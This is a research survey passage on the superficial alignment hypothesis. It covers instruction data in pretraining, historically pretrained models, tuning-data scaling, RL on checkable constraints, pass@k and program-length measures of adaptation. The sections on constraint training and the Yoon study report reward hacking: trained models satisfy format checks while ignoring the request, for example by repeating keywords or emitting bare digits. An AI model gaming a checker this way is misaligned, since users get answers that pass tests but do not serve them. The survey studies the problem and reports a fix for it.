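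Neither benchmark measures whether a model responds sensibly to an open request, and practice at exams may not help with such requests. Raters in An and colleagues' study rejected nearly all responses from the untuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which come from two of the families on Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' list. Their pretraining had not made them answer users by default, though it could still have made them easier to tune.

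### A controlled test of instruction data in pretraining

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Instruction Pre-Training*. They began with 200 million web texts, about 100 billion tokens. A version of Mistral-7B that they had tuned for the purpose wrote about five questions or tasks, with answers, for each of 40 million of these texts. They inserted the resulting 200 million instruction-response pairs after the texts they were based on, and mixed in the data they had used to tune the Mistral model. They then pretrained one model on this corpus and another on the original text, using the same number of tokens for both.

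In a model with 500 million weights, the pairs added to the pretraining text raised accuracy on an easy set of science questions from 50.3% to 54.8%, but lowered it slightly on a test of physical common sense. On MMLU, the two models scored 25.3% and 25.4%, about what guessing would give. When Cheng and colleagues then tuned both models on data from the Flan 2022 collection, the model that had seen instructions in pretraining soon overtook the other on MMLU, and its score kept rising throughout the tuning.

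Two base models can score equally poorly on a test and still respond very differently to the same instruction tuning, depending on what their pretraining text contained. This weakens the argument from small tuning datasets, because the models may have learned some instruction following during pretraining.

The comparison is flawed, though, because a model with 7 billion weights generated the pairs and may have passed on some of its knowledge and reading skill along with the format. Cheng and colleagues think the closer match between the two stages of training explains the faster progress. They did not test whether the base model had become more likely to answer an ordinary user's request.

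### Models that have read only old text

Another way to exclude chatbots and modern instruction data is to pretrain a model on text written before either existed. Several groups have built such models, mostly to study history or to test whether a model can anticipate later discoveries. *LIMA* did not test its small tuning set on a base model that had read few questions with answers, and these models allow a closer approximation of that test than ordinary base models do.

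In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights that they pretrained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They tuned one version on 1,030 examples modelled on LIMA's, including 30 conversations, and another on 287,860 examples. Except for some common function words, every response in both sets used only vocabulary from a historical source passage. Claude wrote most of the instructions for the small set, and a tuned copy of TypewriterLM wrote those for the large one.

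Luo and colleagues tested the tuned versions of TypewriterLM on 376 AlpacaEval requests, selected because someone from the period could plausibly have answered them. They compared its answers with those of GPT-1900, another historical model, whose developer had tuned it on responses from a modern language model. The version tuned on 1,030 examples won 46.5% of the comparisons, and the version tuned on 287,860 won 42.0%. A small set of examples was therefore enough to bring a model trained on no chatbot text roughly level with one tuned on modern answers. But GPT-1900 has less than half as many weights, and the comparison doesn't show how good either model's answers were.

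The larger tuning set seems to have helped on the IFEval prompts suited to the period. Luo and colleagues compared both versions with the tuned version of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter historical model. The version tuned on 1,030 examples did significantly worse than talkie on all four measures, while the version tuned on 287,860 did significantly worse on only one. Here too, a small set did better at producing answers that a judge liked than at teaching the model to follow exact constraints.

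The researchers also gave each model descriptions of historical events and asked it to explain them and state the year. The table covers events from before each model's cutoff date.

| Model | Tuning | Correct information about the event | Correct information and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | None | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1,030 examples | 20.5% | 3.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 287,860 examples | 20.3% | 6.2% |
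| talkie | None | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| talkie | Full post-training | 53.3% | 34.5% |

Training TypewriterLM on about a thousand examples more than tripled the share of events it described correctly, and adding hundreds of thousands more did not increase that share further. A thousand examples can hardly have covered most of these events, so the base model must have known more than it wrote when asked. Modern base models show the same pattern, but TypewriterLM can't have learned it from the modern web.

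*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports a result for talkie that also fits this view. The tuned version scored much higher than the base version on generating text (32.9 vs. 12.6) but only slightly higher on knowledge (22.6 vs. 20.3).

### How much tuning talkie needed

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The researchers first tuned it on instructions and responses taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used preference tuning with Claude as the judge, during which Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude.

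After training on examples from old manuals, the model followed instructions rather poorly by Claude's standards. It needed a good deal of modern feedback before it could hold a conversation. This counts against the idea that any base model of a reasonable size will converse after a little tuning. But the poor result may be due more to the manuals than to the base model, since a cookbook contains few follow-up questions and no summaries of a user's document. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback introduced modern habits. For example, an earlier version with 7 billion weights answered in lists after reinforcement learning.

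Both corpora contain some text from after their cutoff dates. Talkie has information about Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany, and TypewriterLM correctly answered a question about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that leak to a journal that started before 1913 and continued long afterwards, which their date filter let through. Such errors matter a lot for historical research but much less here, because a journal volume from the 1960s contains no conversations with chatbots.

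The more serious limitation is that people wrote questions with answers long before the web. Levine and colleagues could extract tuning data from old reference books because those books pair a need with a response, and Luo and colleagues took some of their conversations from catechisms and parliamentary debates. If a historical model learns to answer requests from a thousand examples, it doesn't need chatbot transcripts or deliberately added instructions in its pretraining text. The T0 conjecture could still be right, though, because the model may have learned from the catechisms.

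A finding that a historical model needs more tuning than a modern one would also be ambiguous. Historical corpora are small, and software has to transcribe them from scans. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, training on such transcripts achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A historical model might therefore need more tuning because it learned less from its pretraining text, regardless of whether that text contained instructions.

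Levine and colleagues have also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie, but on web text instead of old books. The project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. They compared the two models on benchmarks of language, numeracy and knowledge, but not on how they respond to requests after identical tuning. Tuning both on the same thousand examples would show whether web text makes a model easier to tune. Testing whether the questions and answers in that text are the reason would require a third model, trained on the same web text with as many of them as possible filtered out.

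## What larger tuning sets and reinforcement learning add

If tuning mainly teaches a model how to present what it already knows, more tuning data should soon stop helping. Zhou and colleagues saw this in LIMA when they added answers from a single website, but they graded answers only for general helpfulness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with checkable results in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* and found that scores kept rising with more data.

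### How scores grow with tuning data

The researchers tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on one task at a time. They increased the number of examples from 100 to 10,000, or until a task's data ran out. The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), questions that take two steps of reasoning (SubQA), programming (HumanEval+) and instruction following (IFEval). For instruction following, they compared training on Conifer, whose requests contain many explicit constraints, with training on Dolly, whose requests are mostly plain questions.

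For every model and task, the score $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P = a\,D^{1/b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately each time. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$. For Llama-3-8B on maths, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so doubling multiplies the score by $2^{1/7.66}\approx 1.095$. The curve gives 48.0% at 1,000 examples and 52.5% at 2,000. The next five points take another 2,000 examples, and the five after that nearly 4,000. The table shows the same calculation for each of the model's tasks.

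| Task (Llama-3-8B) | $a$ | $b$ | Curve at 1,000 examples | Curve at 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 19.47 | 7.66 | 48.0 | 52.5 |
| Two-step questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 28.1 | 30.7 |
| Programming | 27.14 | 23.43 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| Instruction following, Conifer | 31.06 | 11.90 | 55.5 | 58.8 |
| Instruction following, Dolly | 30.94 | 21.12 | 42.9 | 44.3 |

Each curve is fitted to only a handful of dataset sizes, so other slowly rising curves might fit equally well. The maths curve also can't hold indefinitely, since it would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples. The curve for the two-step questions gives 28% at 1,000 examples, but in another comparison the paper reports 36% for a model tuned on 1,000 examples.

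Instruction following improved more slowly and less predictably than maths, and the kind of example mattered more than the number. According to the fitted curves, 1,000 Conifer examples produce an IFEval score of 55.5, compared with 48.8 for all 15,000 Dolly examples. Conifer's requests resemble those in IFEval, an imperfect measure, so some of the gain may come from practice at that kind of test. Still, a model evidently learns much less about obeying exact constraints from examples that rarely contain them.

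Pretraining also mattered, since models that started out better at a task stayed better at every dataset size. After 1,000 Conifer examples, the curves for Llama 3 show about 56% for the model with 8 billion weights and 68% for the one with 70 billion.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

Raghavendra and colleagues next asked whether the extra examples taught reasoning or only how to format answers. In their maths and two-step training data, each answer broke the problem into smaller questions, answered them in turn and then gave the final result. They used GPT-4o to check the tuned models' wrong answers for format errors and reasoning errors. Format errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset.

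This supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a handful of examples was enough to teach the format. The evidence about reasoning is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o examined only wrong answers, so a model that gets more problems right will almost automatically make fewer reasoning errors. The researchers did not repeat this analysis for instruction following, where format and ability are harder to separate.

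They then compared Llama-3-8B tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model tuned on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the maths test and the maths version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o judged the LIMA version's response better 84.4% of the time and the maths version's better 0.24% of the time. A win rate can therefore make a small general dataset look sufficient even when the model tuned on it gets most answers wrong. On the two-step questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

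The researchers also tested whether tuning helps a model use new facts, with questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly. A version tuned only on LIMA's examples answered 48% correctly, and one tuned on older two-step questions answered 71%. General practice at answering questions thus accounted for some of the gain, but practice at combining facts added more.

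One result from this experiment favours the elicitation view. Before the model received any of the news, tuning on the older questions raised its accuracy on simple questions about the events from 8% to 32%. The tuning data contained nothing about the events, so the model was either guessing better or using knowledge it already had.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification", though that conclusion depends on what score counts as sufficient. In a later summary of his research, Raghavendra says a little tuning gives a model the style of multi-step reasoning, even if its answers are often wrong. Further tuning helps, but he considers the improvement marginal compared with the cost of collecting the data.

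### Lambert's version of elicitation

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis but still thinks post-training mostly brings out what a model can already do. In his 2025 Interconnects post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains a great deal of speed from better aerodynamics. He gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, mostly through changes to post-training.

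Lambert objects to the word "superficial". He says a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its results on tests such as AlpacaEval, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He also says post-training can change behaviour well beyond style, for example by training a model to write out long chains of reasoning. Manning, which publishes his book, describes the same position in its summary of the first chapter.

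Lambert also answers the objection that post-training teaches new skills. Developers have improved models' maths by tuning on as many as 14.3 million examples, which looks more like teaching than elicitation. He replies that most of the gain came early in that training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now does better. He accepts that post-training can teach a new skill, but says it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to the skill in pretraining. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it doesn't establish where any particular skill came from. Lambert also counts midtraining as post-training, though it is usually counted as pretraining, so some of what he says post-training brings out would usually be attributed to pretraining.

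### Few labels and a great deal of training

Lambert's comparison counts problems, but in reinforcement learning a model attempts each problem many times. The same dataset can therefore be small or very large depending on what is counted. For example, in *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) tried to match Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose developers had used millions of human annotations, with only 9,000 labelled examples. The 9,000 examples consisted of 5,000 requests with responses and 4,000 human ratings of responses used to train a judge.

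The base model then produced the rest of the training data. It wrote 100 million new requests, working from a few samples at a time. In each of ten rounds, the researchers selected 50,000 of these requests, had tuned versions of the model write 200 responses to each, and kept the response that the judge rated highest. This produced about 100 million responses, of which they used some 500,000 for training. The whole process took about five days on 512 high-end processors.

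| Model | Average score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, three examples in the prompt | 4.00 |
| Tuned on the 5,000 examples | 7.94 |
| Final ALMA model | 8.22 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 |

On these tests, most of which use a model as the judge, the 5,000 examples in the first stage of tuning produced more than 90% of the total improvement, and the 100 million responses added the remaining 0.28 points. Yasunaga and colleagues do not claim that their model matches Llama 3 Instruct on every kind of task.

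ALMA presents its result as evidence that the base model already had the knowledge it needed. This is plausible, as it was when GPT-3 generated its own tuning data, but the training also made rare responses common. If a model writes a very good answer once in 200 attempts and then trains on that answer, it may learn to write similar ones on the first attempt. ALMA used few human labels but a lot of training, so it is not evidence that a base model needs only a slight adjustment.

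### Reinforcement learning on constraints

Reinforcement learning has become a common way to train models to meet exact requirements. The model writes several responses to a request, a program checks whether each one satisfies the constraints, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so no one has to write a good answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, includes a separate stage of this training with 14,000 synthetic requests.

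Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether models that do well on IFEval can satisfy constraints they have not practised. Their benchmark, IFBench, adds constraints of 58 new types to 300 user requests. One type requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Many models, some with only 2 billion weights, already scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. The researchers conclude that most models had adapted too closely to IFEval's 25 constraints.

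They then wrote 29 more types of constraint for training and combined them with IFEval's own. Models did better on unseen constraints when the training set was larger and more varied, and when each training request contained several constraints, even more than the test requests did. The preference-tuned version of Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so some of what it learned carried over to new constraints.

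Another result suggests that the models had learned something narrower than a general habit of obeying instructions. They did worse when trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 than when the training and test ranges overlapped.

Pyatkin and colleagues also applied this training directly to base models and to tuned models from the same families. The table shows scores afterwards.

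| Family | IFEval, from base | IFBench, from base | IFEval, from tuned | IFBench, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 54.1 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 53.7 | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 46.6 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning from a base model scored a few points lower on IFEval than those that started from an instruction-tuned model, but they did better on the unseen constraints in IFBench. A model can therefore learn to follow constraints of this kind without instruction tuning. The base models may have done better on IFBench because, as the researchers suggest, their prompt encouraged them to reason before answering, rather than because they had skipped instruction tuning. The comparison also omits the base models' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much they improved.

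The trained base models were still not good assistants. The Qwen model that satisfied 87.8% of IFEval's requests had a win rate of only 1.1% on AlpacaEval and solved 15.3% of the GSM8K problems. Even the tuned Tülu model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When a user asked for the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords in the answer, one trained model just repeated the keywords in bold.

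When Pyatkin and colleagues also rewarded responses that a preference model scored highly, the AlpacaEval win rate recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score was only 30%. Much of the earlier gain on unseen constraints apparently came from responses that neglected the rest of the request.

### Later attempts to reward the answer as well

Newer models show the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) applied this training in five settings, using models with up to 8 billion weights. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a language model's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, gave a full explanation without the constraint, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers,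 it wrote a line containing little besides the digits 0 to 4.

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\; p(c\mid y,x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The checking program rewards a response only for satisfying the constraints, the first factor, and not for being likely given the request, the second. The researchers therefore added a small bonus based on the response's probability under the model from before this training. They gave the bonus only within a certain range and no reward at all above it, because otherwise the model learned to repeat predictable phrases. Constraint satisfaction then rose to 34.6% with no loss of quality, which averaged 4.6.

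The correction worked without an outside judge during training, so the earlier model's own probabilities contained useful information about which responses fit a request. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in base models with their ranking test. But the models here had already been post-trained, so some of the information may have come from post-training.

Another remedy is to include requirements for the answer's content among the constraints. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks models to draft documents in which each section has its own requirements, such as covering a tournament's origins or being in German. Training on the constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues barely improved performance on this task and often led models to neglect the content. Training on LIFT's own mixture of content and format requirements produced large gains. Recent models did well when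 constraints applied to single sections, with GPT-5.5 averaging 0.96 out of 1, but no model in the study scored above 0.85 when constraints applied to the whole response.

### More ability or more reliability

To find out whether training added an ability or only made an existing behaviour more frequent, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

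$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90% greatly helps a user who asks only once, even though the model could already produce a successful response.

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured this for instruction following. Before reinforcement learning, pass@64 on IFEval was over 20% higher than pass@1 for both models tested. Reinforcement learning, with a program checking length and format and a language model checking style and content, then raised the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on single attempts. If the 20% means percentage points, the model could already score at least that high with 64 attempts before this training, so the gain would fit an increase in reliability.

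However, a model may meet a word limit by chance in one of 64 attempts. If training then teaches it to adjust its length to the limit, pass@64 may hardly change even though the model has learned something new. Peng and colleagues' model also improved at obeying system prompts and following instructions over several turns, although its training data contained only single exchanges. This looks more like a general improvement in attending to instructions than lucky responses becoming more common. It still doesn't show whether training created that tendency or only made it more consistent.

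The evidence from maths and physics mostly suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or being right more often. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points. However, the starting models could already reason at length, so the study provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to an ordinary base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single run in which pass@1 on maths rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

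Two other studies found signs of new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools. On one category of task, the base model was slightly ahead with a single attempt, but the trained model was four points ahead with 64 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable. Whether reinforcement learning appears to add ability may therefore depend on how much earlier tuning had already enabled the model to do.

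## Counting the bits needed to adapt a pretrained model

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis have measured how little adaptation a base model needs using different units, such as examples (1,000), prompt tokens (1,011) and handwritten rules (three). These units are hard to compare, and none has an obvious threshold below which an amount counts as small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert them all into bits by measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given score from a given model.

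### Task complexity

In their definition, a task $T$ consists of inputs $x$, drawn with probabilities $p$, and a rule $S$ that scores an output. For IFEval, the inputs are requests with checkable constraints, and the score depends on how many constraints the response satisfies. A program $P$ takes an input and returns an output $P(x)$. Its score on the task is the average

$$\text{score}_T(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[S(x,P(x))].$$

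The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

This program must contain everything it uses. To solve 90% of a set of school maths problems, it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it had free access to a language model's weights $\theta$. The complexity given the model is

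$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program running with those weights. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

As a hypothetical example, if a task needed 10 billion bits without a model and 10 million with one, the model would contain 99.9% of the information.

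The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program given a pretrained model. Because the definition includes a performance level, a task can need few bits for a good score and many more for an excellent one. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that scores keep rising with more tuning data. But this version no longer mentions format. A short program might teach a style, a way of reasoning or a habit of answering requests, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

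### Three kinds of short program

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that reaches the target score sets an upper limit on that length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used earlier arguments for the hypothesis to identify three ways to write such a program.

On the data view, adaptation is superficial because a few examples are enough, as in LIMA. The corresponding program contains the examples in compressed form and the code for training on them. When it runs, it unpacks the examples, tunes the model and answers the test questions. The model itself helps with the compression, through a method called arithmetic coding, which uses few bits for text that the model finds predictable. The compressed size is about

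$$-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\ \text{bits}.$$

This code length is the pretraining loss, apart from the base of the logarithm. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode. The better a base model already predicts the tuning data, the shorter the program is.

The parametric view relies on how few weights need to change. Here the program contains a small set of new weights, at 16 bits each. LoRA, a widely used method, keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin, trained matrices to some of the model's large ones. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, this takes $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ new weights, where the rank $r$ can be as small as 1. The researchers also used a variant that learns how many new weights to keep and how precisely to store them.

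The third view, inference control, holds that adaptation is superficial because a developer can leave the weights alone and change only how the model runs. In URIAL, for example, the program contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each request.

The length also includes the Python script, but not the standard software libraries it calls or the work of finding the program. If someone trains an adapter on a million examples, the length includes the adapter but not the examples.

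### A LIMA-sized dataset in bits

LIMA's training set contains about 750,000 tokens. Suppose that the base model predicts them well enough for the average token to cost 3 bits. The compressed dataset is then

$$750{,}000\times 3 = 2.25\ \text{million bits},$$

or about 280 kilobytes. The LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues tuned has 65 billion weights, which take up 1.04 trillion bits at 16 bits each. The dataset is about 460,000 times smaller. The 3 bits are an assumption, but a cost of 2 or 4 bits per token would give 1.5 or 3 million bits, which hardly changes the comparison.

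| Content of the program, without its script | Calculation | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt as long as URIAL's | 1,011 tokens × 3 | 3,000 |
| A rank-1 LoRA addition to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 8,192 weights × 16 | 131,000 |
| A LIMA-sized dataset | 750,000 tokens × 3 | 2.25 million |
| All the weights of a 65-billion-weight model | 65 billion × 16 | 1.04 trillion |

Tuning on LIMA's data can change every weight in the model, so listing the new weights would take the full trillion bits. But anyone with the base model can reproduce those weights from the examples and the training code. This description is shorter, so the bit count is based on it. Going through the examples several times, as Zhou and colleagues did, adds almost no bits, because a script can repeat the training loop.

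### How long the programs had to be

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo3. They built many programs of each kind and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score. Prompts mostly did best at the shortest lengths, compressed examples at medium lengths, and added weights at the longest.

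Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K's maths problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation, and a program of 4,358 bits brought the largest one to 72.2%. If this program was a prompt, as most of the shortest ones were, 3,704 of those bits were the script for the prompting methods and only about 650 were the prompt itself. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a photograph, reached 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. For translation into French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

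Instruction following needed longer programs. IFEval has no training set, so the researchers started from 15,000 requests with the same kinds of constraint as IFEval's. A version of Olmo3 32B trained on these requests with reinforcement learning wrote ten answers to each, and the researchers kept the 37,000 distinct answers that met the constraints. They then looked for the best score any of their programs could reach from different starting points.

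| Starting point | Best IFEval score | Best GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, random weights | 26.6% | 1.1% |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | 49.6% | 58.4% |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | 70.5% | 82.8% |

Pretraining raised Olmo3-7B's best IFEval score by 42 points. The same tuning data could not produce a score close to that from random weights, so the data alone did not contain the ability. But a model with random weights doesn't know English either, so this comparison can't separate instruction following from everything else a model needs from pretraining to write a sentence.

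The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach 68.5%. That is eleven times the estimate for a LIMA-sized dataset. With 100,000 bits, far more than a prompt like URIAL's needs, its score was still well below its best. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pretraining makes possible.

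On IFEval, however, no program built on the pretrained SmolLM3 model came within 20 points of the post-trained model, even when the researchers replaced every weight. For SmolLM3, post-training appears to have raised the best attainable score as well as shortened the program.

One reason a short program was enough may be that the post-trained models had already practised the constraints in the test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the developers of both models had included training data for IFEval and GSM8K in post-training. Pyatkin and colleagues' results on unfamiliar constraints show that high IFEval scores can depend heavily on such practice. To address this problem, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the comparison on translation and natural language inference, but neither task tests whether a model obeys constraints.

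The comparison also doesn't count midtraining as part of pretraining, because the pretrained models come from the end of the first training stage. For SmolLM3, the later stages before post-training used another 3.2 trillion tokens, while post-training used 37.5 billion. So some of the change that the paper attributes to post-training may have happened during midtraining.

### Superficial as a change to the output layer

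Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial by where in the model a change happens, regardless of its size. A model's layers turn the text so far into a vector $h_t$, and the output layer multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ to score every possible next token. The output layer works on one position at a time and can't itself combine information from different parts of the text. Chen and colleagues therefore class whatever a change to this layer can supply as restyling, and call the rest deep knowledge.

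To measure the restyling, they left the other layers of a base model alone and trained an addition $\Delta W$ to the output layer. The aim was to match the probabilities of the tuned version, $P_t^{\text{tuned}}$, by minimising

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t^{\text{tuned}}\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}((W+\Delta W)h_t)\big),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

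| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, new output layer | GSM8K, tuned | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, new output layer | TruthfulQA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 33% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen-3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 40% | 65% | 74% |

The new output layer gave the two Llama models an average of 58% of their tuned versions' gain in maths, but it gave Mistral only about a quarter and Qwen 38%. It also reduced both Llama models' rate of seriously harmful answers to dangerous requests to zero, the same as full tuning, though a model that refused every request would also score zero.

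The base and tuned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. It removed less of the difference in later tokens. In one example about a customer buying three kinds of pastry, the adjusted model copied the tuned model's layout and got the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of tuning is superficial, but that reasoning and combining information from the context are not.

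Style and accuracy are hard to separate in the maths results. Writing out the steps is a matter of layout, but it also gives a model intermediate results to work from, which can raise accuracy. The new output layer did better than LIMA's data or URIAL's prompt in most of these tests, but the researchers gave it an advantage by training it on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing. None of those datasets measures whether a response does what a user asked.

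Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3-7B and found that it produced neither short programs nor high scores. The programs are long because the output layer has so many weights. Llama-2-7B's, for instance, has 32,000 × 4,096, which take up about 2.1 billion bits, more than 900 times the estimate for a LIMA-sized dataset. The researchers also see no reason to call only this kind of knowledge superficial.

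A change to the output layer is a poor measure of how much information tuning adds, but the length of a program is an equally poor guide to what kind of processing changes. A prompt of a few thousand bits can affect the computation in every layer, and may get a model to reason where it would otherwise have guessed. Changing two billion bits in the output layer can only affect which token the model picks, given the vector it has already computed.

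### Upper limits and missing baselines

The measured lengths are all upper limits, because shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining compressed examples with a few trained weights. This didn't help, and they can't tell whether the programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor.

Other work suggests that much shorter programs may exist. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 10,000 weights take up 160,000 bits, and a script to reproduce the random choice of weights adds very few more. If something similar worked for Olmo3-7B on IFEval, the 25 million bits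 would be a large overestimate.

An upper limit on program length can show that a pretrained model needs only a short program, as the superficial alignment hypothesis claims. The paper's other conclusion, that post-training shortens the program by several orders of magnitude, depends on how good the search was for the pretrained model, because an upper limit can't rule out a shorter program that the search missed.

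The framework also can't yet measure what share of an ability comes from pretraining, because nobody has a practical way to estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the length of the shortest program without a model. The only general limit comes from copying the model's weights into the program, which shows that a model can't contain more information about a task than its own compressed size, give or take a small constant. So the premise that a task is complex without a model is plausible but unproven. It is convincing for maths problems, but less so for some of IFEval's constraints, such as avoiding commas.

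Without a threshold for how short counts as superficial, the same length can support either side. The 25 million bits look tiny next to the 112 billion in Olmo3-7B's weights. But at 3 bits per token, they could hold more than 8 million tokens of text, or nearly 70 novels. Someone could reasonably call that a lot of teaching.

The counting rules also matter for the very shortest programs. Switching to another programming language changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a program of 25 million bits but not for one of 4,358 bits, most of which may be the script.

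### How much a few bits can decide

A base model can already produce any answer in the trivial sense that it gives some probability to every possible text. But picking out one particular answer can take many bits, and a program that stored answers would grow with every new request. If a short program works on unseen requests, it must be relying on something general in the model, so a small number of bits shows that the ability is present in more than the trivial sense.

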